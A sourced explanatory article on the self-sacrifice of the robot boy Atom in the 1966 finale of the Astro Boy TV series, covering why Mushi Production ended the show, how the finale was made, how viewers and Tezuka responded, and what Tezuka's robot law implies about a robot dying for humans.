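# Atom's self-sacrifice in the last episode of the 1963–66 Astro Boy television series

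## What was the series, and what happens in its last episode?

*Tetsuwan Atom* ("Mighty Atom") was an animated series about a robot boy named Atom. English speakers know both the boy and the series as *Astro Boy*. The series ran for four years and 193 episodes, and the Japanese network Fuji TV broadcast the last one on 31 December 1966. In that episode, the sun threatens all life on Earth. Atom saves the planet by carrying a device into the sun to bring it back to normal, but he does not come home.

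### The series and its audience

Osamu Tezuka, then a medical student, created Atom in 1951 as a supporting character in a manga serial for the boys' magazine *Shōnen*. Atom got his own serial there in April 1952, and it ran until March 1968, more than a year after the television series ended.

In 1961 Tezuka founded an animation studio, Mushi Production, and needed work that would support its staff. He planned to make a half-hour episode every week. In remarks that his company reprinted for Google Arts & Culture's *Tezuka Osamu the Dawn of TV animation*, Tezuka recalled that the staff thought this impossible, and that he persuaded them by proposing to use fewer drawings and hide the missing movement. The series started on 1 January 1963, in black and white, sponsored by the confectionery company Meiji. It aired on Tuesdays in its first year and on Saturdays after that.

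The series was an immediate success. Its first episode had a rating (the share of television households that tune in) of 27.4%. The highest rating, 40.7% by Nielsen's count, came on 29 August 1964 with episode 84, "The Dolphin Civilization", in which Atom defends dolphins against a man who claims the ocean floor as his own. Animated Views' *Astro Boy 1963 Ultra Collectors Edition Sets 1 2* says that parents in Japan watched with their children, while American broadcasters assumed that only children would watch. Both ratings are from the first half of the run, and the last episode aired more than two years after the peak, so they don't show how many people saw it.

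American viewers did not see the last episode when the series first aired. NBC Enterprises, which sold the English version to local stations, took 104 of the first 124 episodes and stopped in 1965. Its executives had enough episodes by then, and they disliked how violent and cerebral the stories were becoming. The finale first reached American buyers on 29 August 2006, when the distributor Right Stuf included the Japanese version with English subtitles on the bonus disc of its second DVD box. The label's description, preserved in Anime News Network's *Astro Boy* listing, advertised it as "never before seen in the US". Many English speakers who grew up with Astro Boy will not remember the character dying.

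### Where Atom comes from

Tobio, the young son of Dr Tenma, dies in a road accident. In his grief, Tenma, who runs the Ministry of Science, has its scientists build Atom, a robot that looks like the boy. Beethoven's Fifth plays as Tenma brings Atom to life. Tenma accepts the robot as his son for a time, but then notices that it does not grow. He berates Atom for being only a machine and sells him to a circus.

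Hamegg, the owner of the circus, makes robots fight each other in front of an audience. Atom does not want to fight, but he wins. Professor Ochanomizu, who will take over the ministry from Tenma, protests against this treatment and tries but fails to negotiate Atom's release. That night Atom revives some broken robots that Hamegg means to sell for scrap. One of them explodes, the tent comes down, and Atom leads the other robots in to rescue the people inside, including Hamegg. Atom leaves with Ochanomizu only after this, with a new law on the rights of robots in force.

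All of that happens in the first episode, and it sets a pattern for the series. Atom saves people who have treated him badly, even though no one has yet given him a reason to be grateful.

Ochanomizu becomes a father to Atom. He builds him robot parents and later a sister, Uran. He also reactivates Cobalt, a failed prototype of Atom that Tenma had thrown away, and Cobalt becomes Atom's brother. In the manga, the parents attend a lower class at school than their son because they are younger than he is, according to the *Astro Boy* page on TV Tropes, a wiki written by volunteers. The family matters to the ending because, by the time Atom flies into the sun, he has a home, relatives and a guardian who does not like him to fight without need.

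Atom's body makes him the obvious choice for any emergency. He has rockets in his feet, very sharp hearing, machine guns in his backside and an engine of 100,000 horsepower. He can fly into space without a ship.

### What it means to be a robot in this world

Robots in the series think, and at least some feel. Atom is hurt by what Tenma says to him and unhappy at not having a mother. In episode 57 he and Uran go to a robot school to learn to be moved by beautiful things, as humans are. In episode 81 he takes part in an experiment and becomes the first robot to dream, and in the dream he has turned into a human.

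Steven Pearce, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Astro Boy* entry, writes that Atom wants more than anything for people to see him as a real boy, and names Disney's *Pinocchio* as an obvious influence. Atom gets upset when he finds that he lacks a human quality, even one that seems odd to want, such as a sense of fear. One villain tells him that he cannot count as human because he is incapable of evil.

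The law on robots' rights does not make robots equal to humans. Pearce described them as second-class citizens who face bigotry from institutions and the public, and gave the example that only one robot police officer has the power to arrest people. Several plots depend on this inequality. In "Cape Town Lullaby" a man stirs up attacks on robots because he believes they murdered his mother, not knowing that she was a robot and that humans killed her. In "The Robot Fortress" a robot child makes a human child cry in a fight, and the quarrel grows into a war. In a two-part story from August and September 1966, the Blue Knight is a hero to robots because he helps those that humans have mistreated, and humans avoid him out of fear. Tezuka named discrimination as one of the main themes of his manga, along with war and the preservation of nature, and traced them to his childhood in the Second World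 War.

The series also explores the idea of robots in power. In episode 43, a robot becomes the first to lead a nation, and his creator kidnaps him. In episode 103, an alien staircase lures every human away from Earth, and the robots begin to talk about taking it over. So well before the finale, the writers had thought about what robots might do with a world of their own.

In one smaller scene, Atom befriends a girl from the twenty-third century, the daughter of a time traveller whose scheme he has just stopped. She points out that, as a robot, he will probably still be around in her time, and invites him to visit her then. Tenma threw Atom out because he would never grow up, but for the same reason Atom could expect to outlive every human he knew. He gives up that long life in the last episode.

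### "The Greatest Adventure on Earth"

The episode's Japanese title is 地球最大の冒険 (*Chikyū saidai no bōken*). It is usually translated as "The Greatest Adventure on Earth", the title Animated Views' reviewer used. "Earth's greatest adventure" would be just as close, and it suits a story that ends far from Earth. The story takes up one episode, although the Blue Knight's story and two others each had two. "Medusa's Mansion" had aired the week before, on Christmas Eve.

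Something has gone wrong with the sun, and life on Earth will end unless somebody fixes it. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, gives the cause as a sunspot. Real sunspots are dark, relatively cool patches that come and go on the sun's surface without threatening anyone, so the word is probably a loose name for whatever the story imagines has gone wrong.

Regular viewers knew this kind of plot. In "The Artificial Sun", from April 1963, a film producer tries to ruin the Earth with an artificial sun. In "The Flying Lens", from May 1965, a planet shaped like a convex lens drifts close and focuses sunlight on the Earth until the surface becomes unbearable, while people are too greedy to work together against it. Atom had also flown out to deal with an asteroid on a collision course and with cosmic snow that drained the world's energy, and he came back each time.

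According to TV Tropes, Atom is elected President of Earth before he dies. This would be remarkable in a world where almost no robot can make an arrest, though it would fit a series that had already shown a robot head of state. The election is the least certain part of the plot, because it rests on one line by anonymous contributors, and other short descriptions of the ending go straight from the danger to the sacrifice. The evidence for Atom's flight to the sun is much stronger.

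The remedy is a kind of shutter that would return the sun to normal. Atom takes it to the sun himself and does not survive the journey. Tezuka also appears briefly in the episode, as he often did in his own work. In the collected volumes of the manga, he drew himself at his desk, talking to the reader about the stories and sometimes taking complaints from the characters. Animated Views' reviewer mentioned the cameo but, to avoid spoiling the plot, promised only "a surprising end for our hero".

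Atom sacrifices himself in all the descriptions of the ending, and no human orders or asks him to in any of them. This is weak evidence that the flight is his own decision, since a one-sentence summary could easily leave out a request from Ochanomizu or a plea from a crowd. If Atom is indeed President of Earth, the case is stronger, because nobody above him could give the order and he could presumably have sent another robot. However, the robot law in Tezuka's stories obliges robots to serve people, so even a robot nobody commands is not free in quite the same way as a human volunteer.

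The television story ends with Atom's sacrifice, and no one brings him back. Readers of the manga had reason to expect a revival, because Atom had died there before. At the end of the manga's Blue Knight story, he shields an evil count from the knight's last attack and loses his head and half of his upper body. Several attempts to revive him fail before Tenma reappears and succeeds, but Atom wakes without his memories. A dead robot in Tezuka's world can therefore sometimes be revived, if there is a body and someone with the skill to repair it.

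When Tezuka resumed the story in a newspaper comic in 1967, he had aliens find Atom's body, melted but repairable, although the sun would seem to leave nothing to salvage.

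## Why did the series end, and how was the finale made?

The series probably ended because its sponsor, Meiji, decided that it had run its course. Yusuke Nakagawa, who wrote a history of Japanese television animation from 1963 to 1973, gave this explanation in Zoom Japan's *Animation's bond with television*, and added that the series was still very popular and could have continued. Lost American sales, the arrival of colour and the departure of leading animators may have weakened the series, but Mushi Production had faced these problems for a year or more before the last episode.

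### Meiji's decision

Meiji could end the series because it paid for the time slot, and without a sponsor the series had no place in the schedule. An advertising agency, Mannensha, bought the episodes from Mushi and sold them to Fuji TV, which showed them in Meiji's slot.

Meiji seems to have threatened to leave once already, in late 1965, according to Animetudes' *The History of Mushi Pro*, a series of blog articles that draws on Japanese histories and staff memoirs. The story comes from a 2018 account by Keijirō Kurokawa, a producer on *Tetsuwan Atom*. It appeared long after the event, but it fits what Nakagawa says.

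The two accounts differ on how popular the series still was. Animetudes says that as ratings fell during the last two years, Mushi put less into the show. Both accounts could be right. *About Tezuka Osamu*, the chronology on Tezuka's official website, gives an average rating of 25% for the whole run, so the series could have lost many viewers after its 1964 peak and still had a large audience.

Other Mushi series were also struggling. In January 1966 a rival channel scheduled a new monster series against *W3*, Mushi's show about three aliens disguised as animals. Tezuka recalled, in remarks reprinted by Google Arts & Culture, that *W3*'s ratings dropped sharply the following week and stayed low. Meiji may have expected the same to happen to Atom, though this is a guess.

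The best evidence on timing comes from the replacement series. According to Animetudes, Gisaburō Sugii, one of the original directors of *Tetsuwan Atom*, was already planning a show for its slot in spring 1966. Sugii wanted to make something original, but Mushi's managing director, Kaoru Anami, told him to adapt a Tezuka manga, and Sugii chose Tezuka's version of the Monkey King story. The pilot was ready in May, Mushi screened it on 12 June, and work on the series began that summer. *Goku no Daibōken* ("Goku's Great Adventure") started on 7 January 1967, a week after Atom's last episode.

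At least seven months before the series ended, people at Mushi already expected it to end, so the studio's upheavals in the autumn of 1966 came too late to be the cause. Fuji TV had not lost faith in Mushi either, since it gave the same slot to another Mushi series.

### American sales, colour and the loss of staff

Tezuka travelled to the United States in March 1963, and in May Mushi signed a contract to supply NBC Enterprises with 52 episodes. NBC paid about 3 million yen for each, more than five times what Mushi first received for an episode in Japan. Mushi sold NBC another 52 episodes with difficulty, but NBC refused a third batch, which left 89 of the 193 episodes unsold in the United States.

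The series ran for about two more years after this serious loss, but the loss gave Mushi a reason to develop new shows. The most important was *Jungle Taitei* (*Kimba the White Lion* in English), which began in October 1965 and was the first Japanese animated television series in colour.

*Jungle Taitei* earned far more per episode than *Tetsuwan Atom*. Animetudes reports that NBC agreed to pay 20,000 dollars (about 7 million yen) for each of 52 episodes, and Fuji TV about 5 million yen. The sponsor, Sanyo Electronics, wanted the show to help sell its colour televisions. *Atom* stayed in black and white to the end, while its replacement was in colour, as Cartoon Research's *Goku's Big Adventure* (2014) notes. Colour therefore gave the studio and the broadcaster good reason to prefer a new series to a fifth year of *Atom*. It may well have mattered to Meiji too, but Nakagawa doesn't mention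 it as a reason for the decision.

Mushi also moved many of the people who had made *Tetsuwan Atom* to *Jungle Taitei*. At a general meeting on 4 January 1965, it assigned 115 employees to the new series and left 80 on *Atom*. Most of the established directors moved. To keep up with the weekly schedule, Mushi began sending episodes to outside studios, including P Production and Art Fresh, which Sugii had set up with other former Mushi animators. The series continued this way for two more years. Some of its most distinctive episodes date from this period, when Mushi promoted younger directors such as Osamu Dezaki and Yoshiyuki Tomino, who later created *Gundam*.

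### What an episode cost

Mushi first charged 550,000 yen per episode. Nakagawa compares this with a cost of about 3 million yen, which would mean a loss of nearly 2.5 million a week. Animetudes gives much lower costs: 1.3 million yen for the first episode, 900,000 for the second, and between 1 and 2 million after that. Nakagawa's figure may be the usual price of half an hour of animation, since he cites it to explain why nobody had tried a series before.

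Tezuka chose the low price himself. Meiji and Fuji TV had offered 1.2 million yen, and he lowered it to roughly what a live-action episode cost. He did not want to put his partners in a difficult position, and he hoped that no other studio would try to compete at that price. He later said, however, that the sponsor and the station had left him no choice.

Hideaki Itō and Kenji Nagao, two researchers who worked in Mushi's archives, found that the price rose from 550,000 yen to 750,000 around August 1963. Shōzō Sudō, who worked in Mushi's sales department, remembered it doubling after the first 26 episodes.

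Sudō also said, in an account that became public only in 2007, that he, Anami and Tezuka's manager, Yoshiaki Imai, had gone to Meiji without telling Tezuka and obtained a second contract worth another million yen per episode. If this is true, Mushi was receiving at least 1.55 million yen per episode and roughly breaking even, while Meiji was paying far more than the official price for a series whose ratings were falling. But the account depends on Sudō's memory, and it is odd that Tezuka, who was Mushi's president, never noticed the extra money.

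Whatever the exact loss, Mushi covered it with other income. The fee covered only broadcast rights, and Mushi kept the copyright, so it also earned money from merchandise such as toys and from NBC. Nakagawa thinks the studio would quickly have gone bankrupt on the fee alone. Tezuka also put much of his manga income into the company. By 1966 NBC was no longer buying new Atom episodes. *Tetsuwan Atom Club*, the magazine Mushi published for fans, sold poorly and closed in the same month as the series.

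### How Mushi made an episode by 1966

In the first year, the directors mostly worked directly from Tezuka's manga, without a separate script. By 1964 the series was running out of manga stories to adapt, so Mushi hired writers. According to one of them, the science fiction novelist Aritsune Toyota, a writer worked out a plot, then wrote a synopsis, a first draft and a final script. Tezuka checked the synopsis and the script and often sent them back three or four times.

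The episode's director then turned the script into a storyboard, a set of small drawings that show each shot in order. Alongside the drawings, it gave the dialogue, the length of each shot and notes for the background painters or camera operators. Animetudes describes Mushi's storyboards as sheets with five or six drawings each, very similar to those Japanese studios use now.

Animators drew the main poses of each movement, and assistants drew the stages in between. Other staff copied the drawings onto transparent sheets called cels, painted them and photographed them over a background. The director watched a rough version of the film and asked for corrections. The voices, music and sound effects came last. Mari Shimizu, who voiced Atom, said recording one episode could take eight hours because the actors had to start over after every mistake.

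A second of film has 24 frames, and smooth animation needs a new drawing for every frame or every second frame. Mushi often held a drawing for three frames or more, and sometimes used a still picture. To make up for the limited movement, the directors relied on camera movements, fast cutting and a lot of sound. Some actions, however, had a new drawing every two frames, and the episodes Tezuka directed tended to have the most movement.

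Mushi also kept its cels so that it could reuse shots, such as Atom flying, in later episodes. This library became more important after the main animators left. Nakagawa, citing Tomino, says that when an episode was late, the staff filled it with pieces of earlier ones. Starting with episode 120, in 1965, Mushi also built whole episodes this way. Episode 138 contains material from nine earlier episodes. Episodes 142 and 181 are remakes of episodes 10 and 8 with new animation, and the studio simply repeated some other episodes.

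The official chronology lists a 200th broadcast on 22 October 1966, ten weeks before episode 193. At one broadcast a week, episode 193 would have been about the 210th, so about seventeen broadcasts must have been repeats or specials.

### Mushi in the autumn of 1966

Mushi started in 1961 with five people working in Tezuka's house and, by his count, had 550 employees at its peak. The pace was hard on the staff. In March 1966 Yoshitaka Rachi, a 24-year-old assistant animator, died of an ulcer that overwork had probably caused. In August Eiichi Yamamoto, the producer of *Jungle Taitei*, collapsed and took one day off.

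That summer Anami began to reorganise the company. He had come from Mannensha, where he had helped to sell *Tetsuwan Atom*, and he wanted Mushi to support itself on its Japanese fees and merchandise without depending on foreign buyers. On 1 September he moved publishing and copyright into a new company, Mushi Pro Trading, under Imai. It also took over Mushi's debt, which it was to pay off with income from Tezuka's characters. Nakagawa puts the debt at 150 million yen, but Animetudes suggests that he may have confused it with a later debt of the same size. Anami also planned a large new studio and a theme park modelled on Disneyland.

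Tezuka seems to have disliked all this. Tomino remembered him saying that Mushi was no longer his. At a general meeting on 11 October 1966, Tezuka asked the employees whether Mushi should become a group of artists making artistic work or a company of salaried staff producing at an industrial pace.

Accounts of this event differ. Yamamoto remembered a written survey with a choice between experimental films and films that made money, while Nakagawa dates the event to 1971. The October date comes from Itō and Nagao's archival research and is probably the most reliable. According to Yamamoto, most of the staff did not understand what Tezuka wanted from them. Mushi went on making commercial series, and Tezuka had to pay for his experimental films himself.

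Anami collapsed at the studio on 19 December and died of an aneurysm the next day, eleven days before the finale. He was 42. His papers included a contract under which Mushi owed Fuji TV almost 140 million yen and gave up its film assets to the station. Tezuka tried and failed to renegotiate the contract, and the debt contributed to Mushi's bankruptcy in 1973.

### Who made the finale

Tezuka wrote and directed the last episode, according to the official chronology. Animetudes also names him as its director, and counts him among three of the series' first directors who came back in its final year for one more episode each: Sugii for a science fiction version of *Romeo and Juliet*, Yūsaku Sakamoto for a story in which Atom and Uran act in a film studio, and Tezuka for the finale. Tezuka was still checking the scripts and storyboards, but Kurokawa said that he himself and Tomino did most of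 the work of running the series by then.

Tezuka probably drew the finale's storyboard too, since that was normally the director's job on this series. The chronology mentions only the script and direction, but its wording is too inconsistent to settle the question. For episode 90, "The Robot Fortress", it lists Tezuka as storyboard artist and director but omits the script, which Animetudes also credits to him.

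The storyboard for episode 90 survives almost complete and gives some idea of how Tezuka worked. The drawings are fairly detailed, but there is little writing apart from the dialogue. Tezuka described many backgrounds in a single word, such as "sky", and left no instructions for music or sound effects. The animators sometimes added things of their own. In one shot, Tezuka drew a man being hit with a hammer, and the animator added a huge bump swelling up on the man's head.

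Neither the chronology nor Animetudes names the finale's animators, so it is unclear how much Tezuka drew himself. He had animated parts of *W3* when the studio was short of staff. Animetudes describes the finale as full of references to earlier episodes, which could be old footage, new drawings or both.

Tezuka had little time for the finale. Episodes took about a month to make by then, so most of the work probably fell in November and December. On 11 November Mushi presented *Pictures at an Exhibition*, an experimental film that Tezuka had written, produced, directed and paid for. On 23 November Fuji TV showed an episode of the sequel to *Jungle Taitei* that he had written and directed. That month the studio also finished a pilot he had directed for *Ribbon no Kishi* ("Princess Knight"). In December the first issue of his magazine *COM* came out with a new instalment of his manga *Phoenix*.

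The cancellation meant that Tezuka needed a last episode, but it didn't have to end with Atom's death. Atom could have saved the Earth and flown home, as he had many times before. Neither the chronology nor Animetudes' account of the production gives Tezuka's reason for the death, and it would be a mistake to infer one from the studio's debts or his quarrel with Anami's plans.

Tezuka had wanted an ending like this before Mushi existed. While working on *Saiyūki*, a 1960 Tōei Dōga film based on his Monkey King manga, he proposed ending it with the death of the heroine, Rin Rin. Producer Daisaku Shirakawa and director Taiji Yabushita told him a children's film could not end that way, and he gave in.

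## How did viewers and Tezuka respond?

In 1960 two men at Tōei told Tezuka that a children's film could not end with the heroine's death. The finale let him try such an ending on a much larger audience of children, but there is very little evidence of how they reacted. The best-known reaction, a large number of protest letters, came before the broadcast and was about the cancellation. There is more evidence of Tezuka's own response. He had Atom back in print 24 days after the finale, and within months he wrote an essay about how the series had lost its lead.

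### The protest letters

Yusuke Nakagawa told Zoom Japan that protest letters flooded Fuji TV when it announced that the series would end. He did not date the announcement, say how many letters arrived, or quote any of them. The writers were objecting to the end of the series, and they could not have known that Atom would die unless Fuji TV had also revealed the plot.

Nakagawa doesn't name a source for the letters in the interview, but he may well have a good one, since his history of the period is almost 500 pages long. He is unlikely to be relying on memory, because he was six or so at the time. His memories of *Atom* are of watching it at the age of three, collecting the stickers that came with Meiji chocolate, and the theme song, which he can still sing.

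Animetudes' introduction to its history of Mushi calls for at least two testimonies for any event, because witnesses often misremember in good faith. The reported letters about Atom's death don't meet that standard, but they are plausible because Mushi's audience did write letters. Fans of the *Jungle Taitei* manga were angry at how the television version had changed it and wrote to Tezuka, who then complained to the producer, Eiichi Yamamoto. Tezuka wrote and directed Atom's last episode himself, so any complaints about Atom's death would have been about his own work.

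Letters of that kind may have existed, but the 1967 complaints that Animetudes describes are about other programmes. Parent-teacher associations attacked *Goku no Daibōken*, the series that replaced *Atom*, for its absurd and irreverent tone. They then objected to *Ribbon no Kishi*, whose heroine lives as a boy. If the same associations had campaigned against killing a children's hero on New Year's Eve, a history that covers these disputes would probably mention it. This is a weak argument, though, because a child who cried in front of the television would have left no trace in a parents' magazine.

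Critics and broadcasters still thought well of Atom after the finale. On 26 May 1967 Tezuka received the Galaxy Award, a prize from a group of broadcasting critics, for *Tetsuwan Atom* "and other works", according to *About Tezuka Osamu*. Because the award also covered other works, it is weak evidence of what the critics thought of the last episode. On 5 August, seven months after Atom's death on television, Tezuka appeared on a programme about the past hundred years in Japan, on the rival channel TBS. Its subtitle, "Dad Loved Norakuro and I Love Astro Boy", compared Atom's appeal to children with that of Norakuro, a dog soldier in pre-war comics.

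### The finale's rating

Nakagawa also told Zoom Japan that the last episode "had a 20% higher rating", but he didn't say what it was higher than. The phrase could mean a fifth more households or 20 percentage points more, and neither the interview nor the official chronology gives the actual rating.

If he was comparing the finale with the series average of 25%, a fifth more would be 30% and twenty points more would be 45%. The series peaked at 40.3% according to *About Tezuka Osamu*, or 40.7% according to Nielsen, so 45% is impossible if either figure is right.

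Nakagawa may instead have meant the weeks just before the finale, when ratings were probably below the average. Those episodes would have to have rated about 20% or less for a 20-point jump to stay under the record. That is possible, since *Jungle Taitei* had fallen as low as 17% by the summer of 1966. But the finale would then have roughly doubled the show's audience and come close to the series record, and it would be strange for him to describe such a success so casually.

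It's also possible that the interview garbled what he said and the finale's rating was simply higher than 20%. This is a guess, but it would explain why he gave nothing to compare the figure with.

A rating near 30% seems most likely. *Goku* took over the slot a week later and had ratings of around 30% in its first months, so Fuji TV could still draw an audience of that size on a Saturday. However, *Goku* was new and in colour, and may have attracted people who had stopped watching *Atom*.

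Even an exact rating would not show what viewers thought of the ending, because they tuned in before seeing it. A high rating would mean that many people wanted to watch the last episode, though the date may have helped, since many families would have been at home on New Year's Eve.

### "Atom's Death"

A few months after the finale, Tezuka wrote an essay called "Atom's Death" (アトムの死), which Kodansha included in the sixth volume of his collected essays in 1996. According to Animetudes' summary, the essay is about competition. *Tetsuwan Atom* had given rise to television animation in Japan, and the many popular characters and series that followed were now Atom's rivals. Mushi had lost its brief near-monopoly, and Tezuka thought his original bet had failed.

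The bet was probably the low price he had set for the series, which he had hoped would keep other studios away, but it did not do so for long. Nakagawa lists three competing series that began in 1963, the same year as *Atom*: *Tetsujin 28-gō* (*Gigantor* in English), *Eightman* and *Wolf Boy Ken*. The food company Glico sponsored *Tetsujin 28-gō*. *Eightman* was about a cyborg who had to "smoke" a coolant to keep his reactor from overheating, because the sponsor wanted to sell chocolate cigarettes. *Eightman* reached a rating of 25.3% in September 1964.

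*Wolf Boy Ken* fits Tezuka's argument best. It came from Tōei, a much bigger and more experienced company than Mushi, with about 3,000 employees. Tōei had thought that television animation was too crude to appeal to anyone, but *Atom*'s popularity convinced it that there was money in television. It set up a television studio and put Tezuka's former assistant Sadao Tsukioka in charge of its first series.

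Nakagawa is a small example of what Tezuka described. He calls himself a big Atom fan, but he remembers *Little Ghost Q-Taro*, which began in 1965, more clearly. He used to put a white cloth over his head and pretend to be Q-Taro.

Competition soon hurt Atom's replacement, *Goku*, as well. In April 1967 another studio's series, *Ōgon Bat*, began in the same time slot, and *Goku*'s ratings fell from around 30% to 20%. Tezuka asked the staff to turn *Goku* into a series with a new monster every week, and its director, Gisaburō Sugii, walked out.

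Competition only partly explains Atom's decline, because Mushi also weakened the series by moving most of the experienced directors to *Jungle Taitei*. Tezuka's argument is still a reasonable account of how the series went from having no competitors in January 1963 to having many by 1966.

Animetudes's summary of Tezuka's essay doesn't mention the flight to the sun or viewers' reactions to it. The "death" in the essay's title seems to refer mainly to the end of the series and of Mushi's lead. When Tezuka wrote the essay, Atom was appearing in two comics.

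Tezuka's other recorded remarks from these years don't explain the ending either. Defending *Goku* in *Weekly TV Guide* in 1967, he wrote that people choose which magazines to read, but that television "has to cater to the average taste" and offer something anyone can enjoy. That is a surprising view from someone who had just ended a children's series by killing its hero, unless he thought a heroic death would have that broad appeal. He published a separate story, "The End of Atom", in July 1970, according to Astro Boy Wiki's *The End of Astro Boy*. In 1973, the year Mushi went bankrupt, he wrote a series of essays, which Animetudes describes as "tearjerking", about the studio and why it had collapsed.

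### Atom returns in a newspaper

The continuation manga, *Atom Konjaku Monogatari* ("Tales of Atom, Past and Present"), ran in the Sankei newspaper from 24 January 1967 to 8 February 1969. Manga-News, a French site that lists the translated edition, describes it as a sequel set after the end of the first series.

Tezuka undoes the death by having aliens find Atom's melted body, which can be repaired. Atom gets his old life back only briefly. On a spring day in 2017, an explosion catches him underwater, and he meets Scala, an insect-like alien who left her planet on a spaceship because she was tired of being married. On his way home, Atom slips about fifty years into the past.

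Atom is devastated to find himself alone there, and he moves in with Scala, who doesn't know anyone either. Nobody has yet invented the charger he needs, so he can't replace the energy he uses. He asks for help from a scientist called Dr Thrill and from Ochanomizu, who is still a young man and won't become Atom's guardian for decades. The story then follows Atom through the wars of the past and the early development of robots, up to the time when Tenma builds him.

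In one story from this period, Atom travels back to 1969 and stops the US Air Force from bombing villagers in Vietnam. The story is probably part of the newspaper comic, which has a similar journey back in time. Tezuka was writing about a current war, and many of the newspaper's readers would have been adults.

Atom had not died in the original manga either, which continued in the magazine *Shōnen* until March 1968. For almost fourteen months, Tezuka was publishing one comic in which Atom had come back from the sun and another in which he had never gone. A child upset by the last episode could have found him alive in the next issue of *Shōnen*. This may be one reason the death caused so little recorded protest, although it would not have comforted children who only watched the programme.

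These sources don't show that Tezuka brought Atom back in the newspaper comic because of the letters. Nakagawa, who is the source for the letters, doesn't mention the comic in his interview. Manga-News calls the comic a sequel but gives no reason for it, and Tezuka doesn't connect it to the letters in any of his remarks above.

The dates also make it unlikely that reactions to the finale caused the revival. The comic started 24 days after the broadcast, and in that time Tezuka would have had to read the complaints, come up with a new story, agree terms with a newspaper and draw the first instalments. He worked very fast, so it wasn't impossible, but he had probably arranged the comic before the finale aired. The earlier protests against the cancellation could have encouraged him or the newspaper. If he had already planned the comic when he made the finale, he knew that Atom would be back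 within weeks.

Sankei had its own reason to want Atom alive, apart from viewers' letters to Fuji TV. In March 1966 the professional baseball team that carried the newspaper's name, the Sankei Atoms, had adopted him as its symbol, so a new Atom comic would have suited the company.

### Why the English version had no ending

Some American fans have heard that censors kept the ending from them. The pop-culture site Complex says the censors thought it was too dark for children and chose to repeat old episodes instead. It also says that Atom destroyed himself to save the Earth from solar radiation, but doesn't mention the device he was carrying.

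The censorship story can't be right, because the last new episode of the English version aired on 4 June 1965, almost nineteen months before the finale aired in Japan. NBC had already stopped buying episodes, so it never had to decide whether the finale was too upsetting for American children.

There is some truth behind the story. NBC did find parts of the series too violent, and it refused to show an episode in which someone operates on a dog. It also repeated the 104 episodes it had until it withdrew the series in the early 1970s, so for its viewers the series had no last episode. Someone who remembered the repeats and later learned how the series ended in Japan could easily have assumed that the ending was the reason for the repeats.

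The original English master tapes no longer existed when Right Stuf released the English version on DVD, so the company had to combine the best surviving voice recordings with pictures from the Japanese negatives. The finale had never had an English soundtrack, so Right Stuf released it in Japanese with subtitles in 2006, almost forty years after the broadcast. The company also released four earlier episodes, including the first, in Japanese with subtitles.

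Even then, only people who bought the discs could see it. Cartoon Network showed the series again in its late-night Adult Swim slot from 2007 to 2009, but only the first 52 episodes of the English version.

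## What does the ending say about a robot dying for humans?

None of the short descriptions of the finale explains why Atom flies to the sun, so the ending can be read in two opposite ways. If Atom chose to go, he acted as a moral person, whatever his legal status. If he only did what people build robots to do, the ending suggests that it is acceptable for humans to sacrifice a robot when they need to. The finale alone doesn't show which reading is right, but Tezuka wrote a lot elsewhere about what robots owe people and whether they can refuse.

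### What robot law requires

The usual list of Tezuka's robot law has ten articles. Under the first, robots exist to serve people, and the second forbids them to injure or kill humans. Several others keep robots subordinate. A robot must call its maker "father", and it may not go abroad, change its face or become another robot without permission.

None of the articles mentions dying. The ban on harming people doesn't require Atom's flight, because the danger comes from the sun and he wouldn't injure anyone by staying home. Only the duty to serve could require it, and that duty is vague enough to cover anything from carrying luggage to flying into the sun.

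Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are much clearer on this point. Sun Minqiao's (孫旻喬) 2021 doctoral thesis on robots in Japanese popular culture, *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究*, quotes them for comparison. Asimov's robots may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm. They must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and they may protect themselves only when doing so doesn't conflict with either of the other laws. If one of these robots could save the Earth by flying into the sun, it would have to go, even if nobody asked it to.

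Tezuka's robot laws don't forbid a robot from standing by while humans are harmed, and they don't rank a robot's survival below a human's. So they allow Atom's sacrifice but probably don't require it. The laws also bar robots from going abroad without permission, so Atom might need permission to leave Earth if "abroad" includes space.

The servitude reading doesn't depend entirely on the wording, though. If the law defines robots by their service, people may come to expect anything of them. Writing about robots in general, Nobuhiko Baba (2007) describes them as extensions of the human body, which must in principle be convenient tools that humans can control. By that description, Atom's death would be the loss of a very good tool, which is hard to accept after 192 episodes in which he has a family, goes to school and gets his feelings hurt.

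Tezuka also didn't assume that robots are always the expendable ones. Akihiro Yamamoto, in Jawinski and Richter's *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan* (2024), describes a manga story from 1953 in which Atom discovers a secret uranium mine. The workers are all human because robots would rust there. They work for five years and then, sooner or later, die.

### Could Atom have refused?

In *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010), the historian Yuki Tanaka gives good reasons to think that Atom makes his own decisions. Tanaka compares him with Gigantor, the giant robot of a rival manga. Gigantor obeys whoever controls it, so it can fight for justice or for criminals. Atom thinks for himself, and when other robots rebel against humans, he often can't work out whose side to take.

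But Tanaka adds that Atom always ends up serving human happiness, and is often injured or destroyed in doing so. If the outcome is always the same, his hesitation may not mean much. The villain in Pearce's account who faults Atom for being incapable of evil has a point, because we don't usually give people much credit for doing right if they could not have done anything else.

A manga story from July 1954, which Akihiro Yamamoto also describes, makes this problem harder. Atom asks Ochanomizu for a heart that can feel fear, so that he can be like a human for two days. While he has it, he boards a drifting ship full of animals that had been used to study the effects of a hydrogen bomb. The animals give him a note with the schedule of the next tests and the position of another ship carrying animals, and ask him to save them. Atom refuses because he is too frightened. When the two days end, his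 fear disappears and he rescues the animals just before the test. He tells Ochanomizu that he doesn't need a fearful heart.

If Atom has his normal heart in the finale, he flies to the sun without fear. That makes him less brave than a human who did the same, and his construction partly explains why he goes. But he still has a lot to lose, even if he isn't afraid of losing it.

The 1954 story also shows that Atom can refuse, at least when he is frightened. This is only partial evidence. The lives at stake were animals' lives, so the duty to serve people may not have applied.

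One can also ask whether a machine's destruction counts as a death. The manga critic Fusanosuke Natsume (2022), in *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy*, remembers a scene from 1958 in which a villain's gun blows open the hatch in Atom's chest. Atom freezes like a wooden doll, and someone kicks him. As a child, Natsume found it painful that Atom could turn from a living being into an automaton in an instant. He doesn't discuss the finale, but his memory suggests that children who knew Atom was a machine could still feel his destruction as a death.

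### Robots who earn acceptance by rescuing people

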